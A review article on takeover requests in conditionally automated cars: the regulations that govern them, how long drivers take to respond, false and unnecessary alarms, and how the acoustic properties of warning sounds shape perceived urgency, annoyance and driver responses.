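# Urgency, annoyance and false alarms in driver takeover warnings

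## What a takeover request asks of the driver, and how it can go wrong

A takeover request is a warning from an automated car that tells the driver to resume control. Some cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on certain roads and in certain weather, but they have to hand the driving back when those conditions end. They warn the driver with sounds, lights, vibrations and dashboard messages, usually several at once. *Automated driving*, an early leaflet from the engineering society SAE International, uses the term "request to intervene" for this warning, while United Nations vehicle rules use "transition demand".

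A driver has to respond quickly to a takeover request, sometimes after reading or watching a film. But sounds that get fast responses tend to be harsh, and most warnings of rare dangers turn out to be needless. A driver who hears many needless requests may respond more slowly, stop trusting the system or switch it off.

### Partial and conditional automation

Engineers usually grade driving automation on SAE International's scale. Its six levels run from 0 to 5 (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*). At Level 5 the car does all the driving in all conditions. Takeover requests occur mainly at the middle levels.

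In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the international rules for these systems and holds the driver responsible at all times. Under this regulation, the car monitors whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, the driver's eyes are on the road, or both. It warns a driver who has disengaged from the task, and comes to a stop if the driver doesn't respond.

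In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over on request. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, the driver doesn't have to watch the road or supervise the feature while it is on, but must always be available to resume driving. One example is the automated lane keeping system, which drives in place of the driver on motorway-type roads, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows such systems at up to 130 km/h, up from 60 km/h in the original text.

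The UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These systems do not need a driver ready to take over.

### From trigger to manual control

A driver might be watching a film on the dashboard screen of a Level 3 car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway when the car approaches roadworks that have removed the lane markings. Under UNECE's lane-keeping regulation, this is an "unplanned event", like bad weather or a load falling from a lorry, and the car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects one. For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing.

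System faults also trigger takeover requests, as does unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second. The car also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or a touch on the controls. If it has not detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it gives a separate warning, followed by a takeover request after at most 15 seconds.

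In the roadworks example, the request starts as a light signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. The film stops, because the car must suspend on-board entertainment as soon as the request begins. Within four seconds, the request must escalate and include a vibration. The car keeps driving throughout.

Wu and colleagues divide the driver's part in a takeover into perception, cognition, decision and response. Our film-watcher hears the signal and looks up, works out that the lane has disappeared, decides whether to brake or follow the cones, and then moves a hand or a foot. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's response, so it depends on which response the researcher measures. Some studies measure to the moment the hands reach the wheel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 papers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) measure to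 the first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, because, they argue, getting hands to the wheel is closer to a reflex and varies little between situations.

The reviewers cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers give a much lower average, 1.14 seconds, so simulator times may not match those on the road. Some drivers also take much longer than average, and a system designed around the average driver gives them too little time.

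The time budget is the time between the request and the moment by which the driver must have control. Researchers often test seven seconds. At 120 km/h the car covers about 233 metres in that time, and a driver with a takeover time of 2.72 seconds uses up the first 91 of them before touching anything to effect. Liang and colleagues write the relation as

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

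where the buffer is a margin for carrying out the manoeuvre and for errors in predicting how fast the driver will be. From ten studies they calculated a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of a mean takeover time of 2.65. So most of a sensible budget comes after the driver's first input.

A longer time budget is not always better. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, presumably because they can't yet see anything wrong. One study in the review found that seven seconds was suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

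The takeover continues after the driver takes hold of the wheel. When a driver does so in response to a request, a car under Regulation 157 may switch the automation off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, from a gaze at the road or mirrors or from head movements directed towards the driving task. The driver then has to steady the car's speed and lane position. Researchers assess this final stage using measures such as variation in steering angle, lane position and the shortest time to collision.

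### Hits, misses and needless warnings

Signal detection theory, a framework for judging how well a detector separates real signals from noise, defines four outcomes, based on whether there was something to warn about and whether the warning sounded.

| Outcome | Does the car need the driver? | Does a request sound? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | The lane markings end at roadworks, and the car calls the driver back in time. |
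| Miss | Yes | No | The markings end, and the car drifts out of its lane without a warning. |
| False alarm | No | Yes | The car detects an obstacle on an empty road and calls the driver back. |
| Correct silence | No | No | The road is clear and well marked, and the car drives on quietly. |

The false-alarm row is too coarse for studying drivers because it groups all needless warnings together, whatever their cause. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee (2007) proposed classifying alarms by whether the designer intended one in that situation, whether the driver can tell what triggered it, and whether it was useful. This gives eight kinds of alarm, two of which matter most here.

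A false alarm, in Lees and Lee's narrower sense, gets a "no" on all three counts. With the phantom obstacle in the table, for example, sensor noise or a malfunction set off the warning, and a driver who looks up finds an empty road and no explanation. An unnecessary alarm has a visible reason but turns out to need no action. *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance of a Pedestrian Alert System*, a simulator study by Large, Harvey and colleagues, used the standard case, in which a pedestrian walks up to the kerb as if to cross, the alert sounds, and the pedestrian decides to stay put. The sensor worked and the prediction was reasonable. Even a perfect detector would give such alarms if it warned early enough, since people change their minds. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones, 2007) likewise traced needless alerts either to sensor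 error or to a hazard that has since gone away, and noted that earlier warnings bring more of them.

The distinction between false and unnecessary alarms matters because drivers seem to forgive an alarm they can explain. Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016), in *Cooperative warning systems*, found weaker compliance after false alarms but not after unnecessary ones. But the distinction depends on what the driver saw. A driver watching the road sees the pedestrian stop, while one who looks up from a screen two seconds later may see only a person standing on a pavement, and could reasonably conclude that there had been no danger. Some unnecessary alarms will therefore probably feel like false ones to a driver who is free to look away.

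A "nuisance alarm" is broadly any alarm that its recipient judges not worth acting on, whether false or unnecessary. Lees and Lee use the term more narrowly, for alarms the designer did not want but whose cause the driver can work out, such as a roadside object on a bend. Kass reports in *Unnecessary alarms* that about half the forward collision alarms in studies of everyday driving were unnecessary. An alarm counted as unnecessary if the algorithm had worked as designed but the driver responded little or not at all. This is a workable way to count alarms, but it cannot distinguish a driver who rightly saw no need to act from one who has stopped paying attention to the alarms.

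### Unpleasant, too frequent or wrong

A driver who complains about an annoying warning may mean that it sounds unpleasant, comes too often or is wrong. These complaints call for different remedies. Changing the sound would help with a harsh buzzer that correctly announces roadworks, but not with a soft chime that announces an obstacle that does not exist.

Some studies have tried to separate the complaints. The US road-safety agency NHTSA set up a study to compare drivers' annoyance at inappropriate alarms, varying how often they came and whether the signal was a tone or a voice. In the pedestrian study by Large and colleagues, annoyance ratings did not change significantly as the share of needless alerts rose from 20% to 80% across conditions, though trust did. This result is only suggestive, because the conditions with fewer needless alerts also gave later warnings, and lateness can itself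 irritate drivers.

Perceived urgency is how strongly a warning seems to demand immediate action. Annoyance is how irritating or unpleasant it is. Researchers measure both by asking people to rate a warning on a scale after hearing it or driving with it. Marshall, Lee and Austria, in *Alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, found that changes to a sound affect the two ratings differently, which suggests that urgency and annoyance are separate impressions. The wording of the question also matters. Large and colleagues asked "How annoying was the system?" after each drive, with answers from 1 to 10. A driver's answer could reflect the sound itself, how often it played, or the system's mistakes, whereas a listener rating a single sound in a laboratory is almost certainly judging only the sound.

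Trust in a collision warning system is an attitude, which Lees and Lee take to be the driver's view of whether the system will help identify hazards when the situation is uncertain and the driver is vulnerable. They measured it with a questionnaire in which drivers scored statements such as "I trust the driver support system" from 1 to 5.

Compliance and reliance are both behaviours, and the distinction between them comes from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means taking the action a warning calls for when it sounds. Lees and Lee measured it by how often drivers braked after an alarm and how much speed they lost. A driver who brakes after a pedestrian alert may be braking for the pedestrian, so the study also put drivers with no warning system through the same events. Studies of takeover requests usually measure whether the driver takes over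 and how long it takes.

Reliance means assuming that all is well while the warning system is silent. It is harder to observe, since the evidence is mostly what the driver doesn't do. Researchers can record how often drivers glance at the road, or how much of another task they complete. Lees and Lee had half their drivers search for phrases on a touch-screen. Those with a warning system did not complete significantly more searches than those without, so there was no sign that the alarms led drivers to look away more. At Level 3, drivers are allowed to look away and may assume they are safe while the system is silent, so a failure to warn is far more dangerous than it would be for someone watching the road.

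### How a takeover request differs from a collision warning

Much of the evidence on needless warnings comes from collision warnings, which alert a person who is already driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes hazard warnings from its automation levels because they neither do any of the driving nor change the driver's role. A driver who hears one can check the road at a glance and carry on, and ignoring a false alarm does no harm.

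A takeover request is harder to check than a collision warning because the driver may be looking elsewhere and must first find out what the traffic is doing. Sometimes the reason for the request is not visible even then. A failed sensor, for example, is a good reason to hand over control, but the driver cannot see the failure by looking at the road. Lees and Lee call an alarm "incomprehensible" when it is useful and the designer intended it, but the driver cannot make sense of it. They expected that drivers with little trust in the system might ignore such alarms. Experience also does little to correct the driver's judgement, because a driver who obeys a takeover request never finds out whether the car would have managed alone, while one who ignores a collision warning soon learns whether it was right.

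Ignoring the request is also riskier, because the automation may be about to disengage, leaving nobody driving unless the car can stop itself. SAE International (2016) warned that a Level 3 system that can do all the driving within its limits may not be able to bring the car to safety in every situation outside those limits. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a later revision of the standard clarified that some automated fallback is possible at Level 3.

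UNECE's Regulation 157 requires the car to begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver has not responded, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the takeover request started. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once, possibly with reduced capabilities. A car that cannot change lanes during the manoeuvre stops in its current lane, which is hazardous on a motorway. Wu and colleagues point out that many cars doing this at the same time could cause congestion or accidents.

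In the takeover sequence that Liang and colleagues describe, the car also performs fallback actions, such as slowing down, alongside the request. Their time budget ends when the system disengages. If the automation in an experiment simply switches off at that point, drivers who ignore a request face worse consequences than they would in a car that keeps steering and then stops. How readily people ignore requests in such an experiment may therefore not predict well how readily they would ignore them in such a car.

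## How the properties of a sound create urgency and annoyance

A takeover request can sound like a polite reminder or an emergency, depending on how fast, high, long and loud its sounds are. Psychologists have measured the effects of these properties since the 1980s, at first for helicopters, aeroplanes and hospital equipment. They know a good deal about what makes a sound urgent, but less about what makes it annoying or how far a designer can raise urgency without also raising annoyance.

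### The parts of a warning sound

Many of the sounds in this research follow a method that the hearing researcher Roy Patterson wrote for civil aircraft in 1982, which Hellier and Edworthy (1989) describe in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*. The designer works out how loud the warning has to be against the background noise, then makes a pulse, a single sound lasting 100 to 300 milliseconds. The designer repeats the pulse several times at different pitches, with gaps in between, to make a burst of one or two seconds. A complete warning consists of several bursts separated by silences, so that people can still talk to each other while it sounds.

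A single pulse has a fundamental frequency, which is the lowest frequency in it and the one listeners hear as its pitch. It also has harmonics, which are higher frequencies, usually at whole multiples of the fundamental, so a 300 Hz pulse also contains 600 Hz, 900 Hz and so on. Its envelope is how its loudness rises and falls. Other properties, such as speed, rhythm, the number of repetitions and the shape of the melody, exist only in a sequence of pulses.

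Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis (1991), in *Improving auditory warning design*, tested most of these properties and found that each had a clear and consistent effect on perceived urgency. Listeners judged a sound more urgent when its pulses were faster, its pitch was higher, and its harmonics sat at irregular frequencies instead of whole multiples of the fundamental frequency, according to the summary by Suied, Susini and McAdams (2008) in *Evaluating Warning Sound Urgency With Reaction Times*. A syncopated rhythm, with pulses off the beat, sounded slightly less urgent than a regular one. Edworthy, Loxley and Dennis then used their results to predict how listeners would rank 13 warnings by urgency, and the predicted order correlated strongly with the listeners' actual ranking.

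NHTSA traced most of the urgency of forward collision warnings in cars to five properties of the sound: frequency, harmonics, pulse duration, the gap between bursts, and the "peak-to-total-time ratio", which is roughly the share of the pulse spent at full loudness. This ratio is higher when a pulse starts and stops abruptly than when it fades in and out.

In a laboratory experiment with three loudness levels, NHTSA found that louder signals were more noticeable, urgent and annoying, especially against the noise of heavy rain or a half-open window. On the road, NHTSA found that signals at 65 decibels typically lost much of their urgency in a noisy car, and listeners often failed to detect some of the sounds. But sounds of about equal loudness still differed substantially in urgency, even in a quiet car. A warning therefore has to be loud enough to hear, but designers can then make it more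 urgent without raising the volume further.

### Stevens's power law

The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in 1957 that the felt strength of a stimulus grows as a power of its physical size. For warnings, the law takes the form

U = kS^m

where U is perceived urgency, S is the physical value of a property such as pulses per second, and k is a constant that depends on the units and the rating scale. The exponent m shows how steeply urgency grows. With an exponent of 1, doubling the property doubles the urgency, and with a smaller exponent it does less. Researchers find m by plotting the logarithm of the ratings against the logarithm of the property. If the law holds, the points fall on a straight line with slope m.

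Hellier and Edworthy applied this in 1989 with 12 psychology students. In the speed experiment, a 200-millisecond pulse repeated with a gap of anything from 950 milliseconds down to 9, while the whole burst stayed about the same length. The students rated each burst from 0 to 100, with 100 standing for the most urgent sound they could imagine, and tried to keep the ratios right, so that a sound twice as urgent got twice the number. Their ratings fitted the equation

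urgency = 18.32 × (2500 / t)^0.61

where t is the time in milliseconds from the start of one pulse to the start of the next. For the slowest burst t is 1,150, and the equation gives an urgency of about 29. For the fastest t is 209, and it gives about 83. The fit was remarkably close, with the straight line accounting for 99.7% of the variance in the plotted ratings.

Two companion experiments gave exponents of 0.69 for the number of repetitions and 0.49 for length, so making a burst longer was the weakest of the three methods. The exponent for repetitions partly reflects length, because a burst with more repetitions at the same speed also lasts longer.

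Later work put speed much further ahead. Russo and Jones (2007), in *Urgency is a non-monotonic function of pulse rate*, cite exponents of 1.35 for speed and 0.37 for pitch from Hellier and Edworthy (1999), *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings*. With these values, doubling the speed multiplies urgency by 2^1.35, or about 2.5. Doubling the pitch, which raises it by an octave, multiplies urgency by 2^0.37, or about 1.3. To match the effect of doubled speed, the pitch would have to rise by a factor x such that

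x^0.37 = 2^1.35, so x = 2^(1.35/0.37) ≈ 12.5

A 300 Hz pulse would have to climb to about 3,760 Hz, close to the top note of a piano.

Takeover requests also sound more urgent when the beeps repeat faster. In *Take-over requests in highly automated driving*, Bazilinskyy, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) analysed answers from 1,692 people in 91 countries, recruited online. The participants heard pairs of beeps, with 2 seconds, 1 second, 750 milliseconds or 430 milliseconds between pairs. Their average agreement that the sound was urgent, on a five-point scale, rose from 2.28 for the longest gap to 4.20 for the shortest. The four averages fell almost exactly on a power curve with an exponent of 0.66.

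| Source | Property | Exponent | Doubling it multiplies urgency by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellier and Edworthy (1989) | Speed | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| Hellier and Edworthy (1989) | Repetitions | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| Hellier and Edworthy (1989) | Length | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| Hellier and Edworthy (1999) | Speed | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| Hellier and Edworthy (1999) | Pitch | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| Russo and Jones | Speed, 3 to 18 pulses per second | 1.10 | 2.1 |
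| Russo and Jones | Pitch, 35 to 200 Hz | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Bazilinskyy and colleagues | Beep rate | 0.66 | 1.6 |

The exponents for speed range from 0.61 to 1.35, a wide range for a relationship that looks like a law. The rating scale is probably part of the reason. A listener who has already "strongly agreed" that one sound is urgent can't rate the next one higher, which flattens the curve. The 1989 scale also had a ceiling. Russo and Jones let listeners use any numbers they liked, and got 1.10. Hellier (1991), in *An Investigation into the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, compared several rating methods and recommended either this free choice of numbers or cross-modality matching, in which people show how urgent a sound is by adjusting a stimulus in another sense.

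Because of the scale problem, comparing speed with pitch within a single study is safer than mixing exponents from different studies. Russo and Jones's exponents imply that pitch would have to rise about elevenfold to match a doubling of speed. This is close to the twelvefold figure above, so the advantage of speed over pitch seems reliable even though the exact exponents seem uncertain.

### Where the law stops working

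The numbers above hold for the range of sounds that the researchers played, but they soon become inaccurate outside it. In the 1989 equation, urgency reaches the maximum of 100 when pulses start about 155 milliseconds apart. The pulses lasted 200 milliseconds, so at that spacing they would overlap. A designer who wants a faster pulse rate would have to use shorter pulses, which are a different sound from the one tested.

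Russo and Jones tested shorter pulses by playing 30 listeners bursts of white noise at 13 rates, from about 3 to 200 per second. Urgency rose until about 18 pulses per second, fell, and then rose again to a second peak at 200. At low rates, people hear separate pulses, and faster ones sound more urgent. At intermediate rates, the pulses come too fast to pick out but too slowly to make a clear note, and the sound loses urgency. Extrapolating from the low rates alone would have wrongly predicted a rise here. Above about 35 per second, the pulses fuse into a buzzing note whose pitch rises with the rate, and a higher note sounds more urgent.

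Similarly, lengthening the pulses in a warning makes it more urgent only up to a point. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe an experiment by van Erp, Toet and Janssen with 25 combinations of pulse and gap lengths, both ranging from 100 to 1,600 milliseconds. For a 100-millisecond pulse, urgency rose from 2.3 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale as the gap shrank from the longest to the shortest. For any given gap, the warning was most urgent when the pulse lasted as long as the gap. Longer pulses made it less urgent, perhaps because the warning starts to sound like a continuous tone with interruptions.

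In a follow-up to the 1991 paper, Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993), *Improving auditory warning design*, used the exponents to calculate changes in three properties that should each add the same amount of urgency. They then combined these changes in new sounds. The exponents predicted the order of urgency well, but some properties still contributed more than others. One explanation the researchers offer is that a single step of urgency takes up a different share of each property's usable range. A twelvefold rise in pitch, for example, takes up most of the range that a car's loudspeaker can reproduce and an older driver can hear.

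The reason fast, high sounds feel urgent is less clear. Russo and Jones mention that people speak faster and at a higher pitch when they are agitated, so listeners may hear the warning as they would hear a voice. Hellier considered whether urgent sounds seem to last longer. Speeding up a sound did make it seem longer, but another change that raises urgency made it seem shorter, so perceived duration can't fully explain urgency.

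### Urgency mapping

Designers want this degree of control so that they can make a warning sound as urgent as the situation is, a principle called urgency mapping. Hellier and Edworthy argued in 1989 that this helps listeners judge how quickly to respond and, when several warnings go off together, which to deal with first.

Takeover requests vary in urgency. A car a few minutes from the driver's motorway exit can give plenty of notice, while one that comes upon a new accident can give almost none. If both requests use the same harsh alarm, the driver cannot tell from the sound how much time is left, and has to put up with an emergency signal for a routine event. UNECE's Regulation 157 requires the request to escalate within four seconds, which is also a kind of urgency mapping, because the situation becomes more urgent as the time left to take over runs out.

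People seem to want requests that differ in this way. Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked 1,692 people which signals they would like in each of five situations. The most popular choice for leaving the motorway was a sound alone. For an accident ahead, 774 people chose sound, light and vibration together, and 687 chose the same combination for a failure of the automation. The participants were only imagining a drive, and few can have experienced a real takeover request by 2015, when the survey ran.

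Urgency mapping also requires designers to be able to make sounds less urgent, and they can use the exponents for this too. With an exponent of 0.66, halving the beep rate cuts perceived urgency by about a third, without any change to volume or tone.

### What each property costs in annoyance

Making a warning more urgent can also make it more annoying. Marshall, Lee and Austria (2007) provide the most direct test of this tradeoff, because they measured both urgency and annoyance for the same changes in sound. In three experiments with 72 participants in all, they varied nine properties of an alert and asked people to imagine it as a collision warning, a navigation alert or an e-mail notification.

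Four of the nine properties affected urgency substantially more than annoyance: pulse length, the gap between pulses, the type of sound, and the alert duty cycle (the share of the alert that is sound rather than silence).

The remaining properties did not have this clear advantage. They included the formant (a prominent band of frequencies, similar in effect to the harmonics), how abruptly the alert started and stopped, the share of each burst filled with sound, and the interval between bursts. A designer who needs more urgency would do better to adjust the length and spacing of the pulses than to sharpen their tone or make them start more abruptly. But all nine properties influenced annoyance to some extent, so using any of them to raise urgency would also add some annoyance.

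People judged the same sounds differently depending on the situation they imagined. In high-urgency situations, the rated appropriateness of an alert depended strongly on how urgent it sounded, and in low-urgency situations, on how annoying it was. This is a good argument for urgency mapping, since it suggests that people accept a harsh sound as a collision warning but resent it as an e-mail alert. None of the three situations was a takeover request. A request well ahead of a motorway exit is probably like the navigation alert, and a request for an obstacle in the lane is probably like the collision warning, so annoyance should matter most for the routine requests that drivers hear most often.

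### Can urgency and annoyance come apart?

Other evidence suggests that urgency and annoyance are hard to separate. In NHTSA's loudness experiment, ratings of noticeability, urgency and annoyance were highly correlated.

This is consistent with the results of Marshall and colleagues. Louder sounds are both more urgent and more annoying, so the two ratings will rise together in an experiment that varies loudness, even if other properties could affect one more than the other. Marshall and colleagues varied properties such as the length and spacing of the pulses, so their study is more useful to someone who can redesign the sound.

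Asking people only whether a warning is appropriate can hide how annoying they find it. If they judge a crash warning mainly by how urgent it sounds, they may approve of a sound for emergencies even though they would not tolerate hearing it several times a week.

Bazilinskyy, Eriksson and colleagues (2017), in *Usefulness and satisfaction of take-over requests for highly automated driving*, compared results from four experiments that used the same questionnaire. Drivers in simulators rated loud beeps as useful but not satisfying takeover requests. They rated vibrations in the seat as both, which suggests that a request doesn't have to be unpleasant for drivers to find it useful. But vibration only works while the driver is touching the part that vibrates.

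### Spoken requests

Speech can also separate urgency from annoyance, because words can convey urgency. In the survey by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, participants compared a female and a male voice, both saying "Please take over!", with beeps, a bell and a car horn. About 60% picked one of the two voices as the most urgent sound. The horn came next with 26%, and more than half of participants picked it as the most annoying. Participants were most willing to have the voices as takeover requests and least willing to have the horn. These answers show that the most urgent sound need not be the most annoying one, but not how far apart the sounds were, because each person could choose only one sound per question.

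In *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving*, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017) used 140 synthetic speech recordings that varied in speaker, speed, wording and background noise. They analysed ratings from 2,669 people, each of whom heard ten recordings. Faster speech was rated more urgent for every speaker. Pleasantness rose with speed at first and then fell, peaking at a different speed for each speaker. Speeding up a slow voice therefore made it both more urgent and more pleasant until it reached that peak, after which any further gain in urgency made it less pleasant.

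More urgent wording also tended to be less pleasant, with a correlation of −.72 between urgency and pleasantness across 14 phrases. "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" were the most urgent phrases, and "Could you please take over?" was the least. Unpleasantness is not quite the same as annoyance, but speech evidently has this problem too. One voice, processed to sound like a man shouting from a distance, had the highest average urgency and the lowest average pleasantness. It was also the hardest to understand, possibly because the recording was quiet.

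Speech also has practical drawbacks. A sentence takes time to say, and Bazilinskyy and de Winter note that drivers might confuse "take over" with "overtake". The participants in both surveys listened at home on their own equipment, and they were not driving. A voice that seems pleasantly clear at home might be hard to follow over a film or a conversation in the car.

### Learned meaning and the individual driver

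The acoustic properties of a warning predict its urgency well when people have never heard the sound before, but may predict it less well once people have learned what the sound means. In *Perception of urgency and alarm design*, Drake, Rivenez and colleagues confirmed that acoustic properties played an important role in the perceived urgency of artificial alarms, but could not confirm this for real ones. Suied and colleagues report a similar result from Guillaume and co-workers, who used recordings of alarms from military aircraft. Some of these alarms did not have the urgency that their acoustics predicted, possibly because the operators had learned what each one meant. For example, a tone that has always meant an engine fire will presumably sound urgent to a pilot, whatever its pitch or speed.

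Learned meaning also affects annoyance. Fagerlönn (2011), in *Designing Auditory Warning Signals to Improve the Safety of Commercial Vehicles*, concluded from four studies that a warning's physical properties are not enough to predict how annoying it will be. What the driver has learned to associate with the sound, how well the sound fits the event, and differences between drivers may also matter. One of the studies compared three kinds of traffic warning: sounds that resembled the road user they stood for, spoken keywords, and short musical phrases with no natural link to what they stood for. Fagerlönn concluded that sounds with a meaningful link to the event were easier to learn and less annoying than arbitrary ones.

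This complicates the idea of separating urgency from annoyance by acoustic design alone. Marshall and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since a sound's annoyance mattered more or less depending on what people imagined the sound was for. Culture may add to the variation. Bazilinskyy and de Winter cite a study in which German listeners found a bell sound pleasant, perhaps because it reminded them of church, while Japanese listeners found it dangerous and unpleasant. Culture seems to matter less for simple beeps. In all the countries compared in the 2018 survey, people rated the fastest beeps as more urgent than the slowest, with no clear pattern by national income.

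Fagerlönn also asked truck drivers and vehicle developers which features of a warning mattered to them. Drivers placed significantly more importance than developers on making warnings less annoying in highly urgent situations. He suggests that developers may follow a "better safe than sorry" strategy and neglect annoyance and startle when the danger is serious. The drivers' answers give reason to question the idea that people don't mind an annoying sound as long as the situation is urgent, which comes largely from volunteers judging sounds for imagined events. Professional drivers have to work with these alarms in their cabs.

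If learned meaning matters this much, a laboratory rating measures only a driver's first impression of a takeover sound. With use, the driver will come to associate the sound with whatever usually follows it. A gentle chime that keeps interrupting a film for no good reason could become more annoying than its acoustics would suggest, and perhaps seem less urgent.

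## What an urgent warning does to the driver's response

A driver who hears a takeover request has to look up, move a hand or foot, brake or steer, and then keep the car steady, whereas a listener rating urgency in a laboratory only has to judge the sound. Urgency might help at one of these stages and do harm at another, for example by making the driver grab the wheel sooner but then swerve. Researchers have timed most of the stages separately, some in self-driving cars and others in ordinary cars with collision warnings. Their results suggest that urgency mostly affects the first movement and often saves little time.

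### Noticing and recognising the request

A takeover request's urgency can affect drivers only if they notice the request. Politis (2016), in *Effects of Modality, Urgency and Situation on Responses to Multimodal Warnings*, had 21 people play a memory game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself at about 70 mph. About every half minute, the car issued a takeover request as speech, text on the main screen, a vibration at the wrist, or a combination of these. When the request was text alone, participants responded correctly only 40% of the time and took 6.9 seconds on average, with each missed request counted as ten seconds. With every other form of request, they responded correctly at least 88% of the time.

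*Using Multimodal Displays to Signify Critical Handovers of Control to Distracted Autonomous Car Drivers* (Politis, Brewster and Pollick, 2017) describes a similar experiment with 20 people in which every request was an emergency. The automation failed just as the car in front braked, and the participants had to press the brake pedal. They took 2.24 seconds to brake after a visual request alone, 1.36 seconds after vibration alone, and 1.00 second after a request that combined sound with the visual signal.

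Adding sound saved 1.24 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h covers about 41 metres. All the requests in this experiment were highly urgent, so the gain came from catching the attention of participants who were looking elsewhere. Visual requests did much better when they appeared on the tablet, where the participants were already looking.

*The Effect of Urgency of Take-Over Requests During Highly Automated Driving* (Naujoks, Mai and Neukum, 2014) reports a similar comparison with 16 people in a moving simulator. Drivers took over faster and held their lane better when a tone accompanied the visual request, especially in difficult situations, according to a summary in *Drivers' Individual Design Preferences of Takeover Requests in Highly Automated Driving* (Brandenburg and Epple, 2019).

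Once the driver can hear the request, a more urgent sound may still be quicker to recognise. In another of his experiments, Politis asked people steering a simulated car to identify warnings as high, medium or low in urgency by pressing one of three buttons on the wheel. They identified the high-urgency warnings fastest. Every response was a button press, so a difference in movement cannot explain the result. But the high-urgency sounds and vibrations were also about nine decibels stronger than the medium ones, and the urgent sentences were shorter. Recognising urgency is also only a small part of a takeover, because the driver still has to find out where the other cars are.

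### The first movement

Wiese and Lee (2004), in *Auditory alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, describe in detail how the driver's foot responds after a warning, although their drivers were in control of the car throughout. In their first experiment, 16 people in a simulator followed another car along a rural road while using voice commands to answer e-mails about online auctions. Occasionally the car ahead braked and a collision warning sounded. Half of the collision warnings were false alarms.

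The milder of the two warnings played at 61 decibels, with sound filling 76% of each burst. The more urgent one was 17 decibels louder, with sound filling 94% of each burst. With the urgent warning, drivers released the accelerator about 325 milliseconds sooner after the car ahead began to brake, but they took longer to move their foot to the brake, 780 milliseconds instead of 584. By subtraction, they reached the brake pedal only about 130 milliseconds sooner than with the milder warning.

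The drivers also braked slightly less hard after the urgent warning, at a peak of 0.53 g compared with 0.55 g. Wiese and Lee's explanation is that drivers who come off the accelerator early can brake more gradually and with more control. Gentler braking gives the driver behind more time to react, but a difference of 0.02 g is tiny.

Another result from the same experiment gives some reason to doubt the 325-millisecond figure. Wiese and Lee also varied the urgency of the e-mail alert, and drivers released the accelerator about 350 milliseconds sooner in drives with the more urgent version. Most of this difference came from occasions when no e-mail alert had sounded just before the collision warning. Wiese and Lee found this difficult to explain, as it is hard to see how the alert could have sped up braking on those occasions. With only 16 drivers, chance may have had a large effect on the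 averages.

The second experiment used 16 new drivers and a much wider range of sounds. Sound filled either 20% or 80% of the warning, which lasted either 0.44 or 2.26 seconds. Neither change significantly affected how soon drivers released the accelerator. But drivers again took longer to move to the brake when sound filled more of the warning, 1.05 seconds compared with 0.79.

This does not fit well with the explanation that drivers were using up a head start, because this time they had no clear head start. Wiese and Lee suspect that the experiment was too small to detect a faster release, but add that such a small effect may have little practical importance. Alternatively, an intense warning may make drivers lift their foot and then hesitate while they work out what is wrong.

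Practice made a larger difference than any change to the sound. In the second experiment, drivers took 1.10 seconds to release the accelerator in their first drive and about 0.62 seconds in their second, and all three collisions happened in the first drive. By the second drive, they had presumably learned what the warning meant or come to expect the car ahead to brake. Drivers on the road rarely get practice at emergencies, so their responses may be closer to those in the first drive.

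These results are also hard to apply to a takeover request. A driver in conditional automation probably has both feet on the floor, so accelerator release, the stage at which Wiese and Lee found the largest gain, may not occur in a takeover.

Politis varied the urgency of actual takeover requests in the experiment with the memory game. The most urgent was "Danger! Collision imminent. You have control!" A medium-urgency request reported a weak GPS signal and asked whether the driver wanted to take over, and a low-urgency request reported a road toll ahead and asked the same question. On average, drivers responded in 2.15 seconds to the collision warning, 3.41 seconds to the GPS request and 3.45 seconds to the toll request.

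Urgency appears to have cut response time by more than a second here, but the tasks differed. For the collision, participants had to brake because the car in front was braking. For the GPS signal and the toll, they had to press a button on the steering wheel, and nothing was wrong on the road. So the difference could be due to the danger they saw or to the movement they made, as well as to the sound.

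Comparing the GPS and toll requests is fairer, because both called for the same button press. Participants had rated medium-urgency messages as clearly more urgent than low-urgency ones but responded to them only 0.04 seconds sooner, so the extra urgency seems to have made almost no difference to speed. However, they had been told to respond to every request as quickly as possible, which may have hidden a difference that would appear among drivers who felt free to finish their game first.

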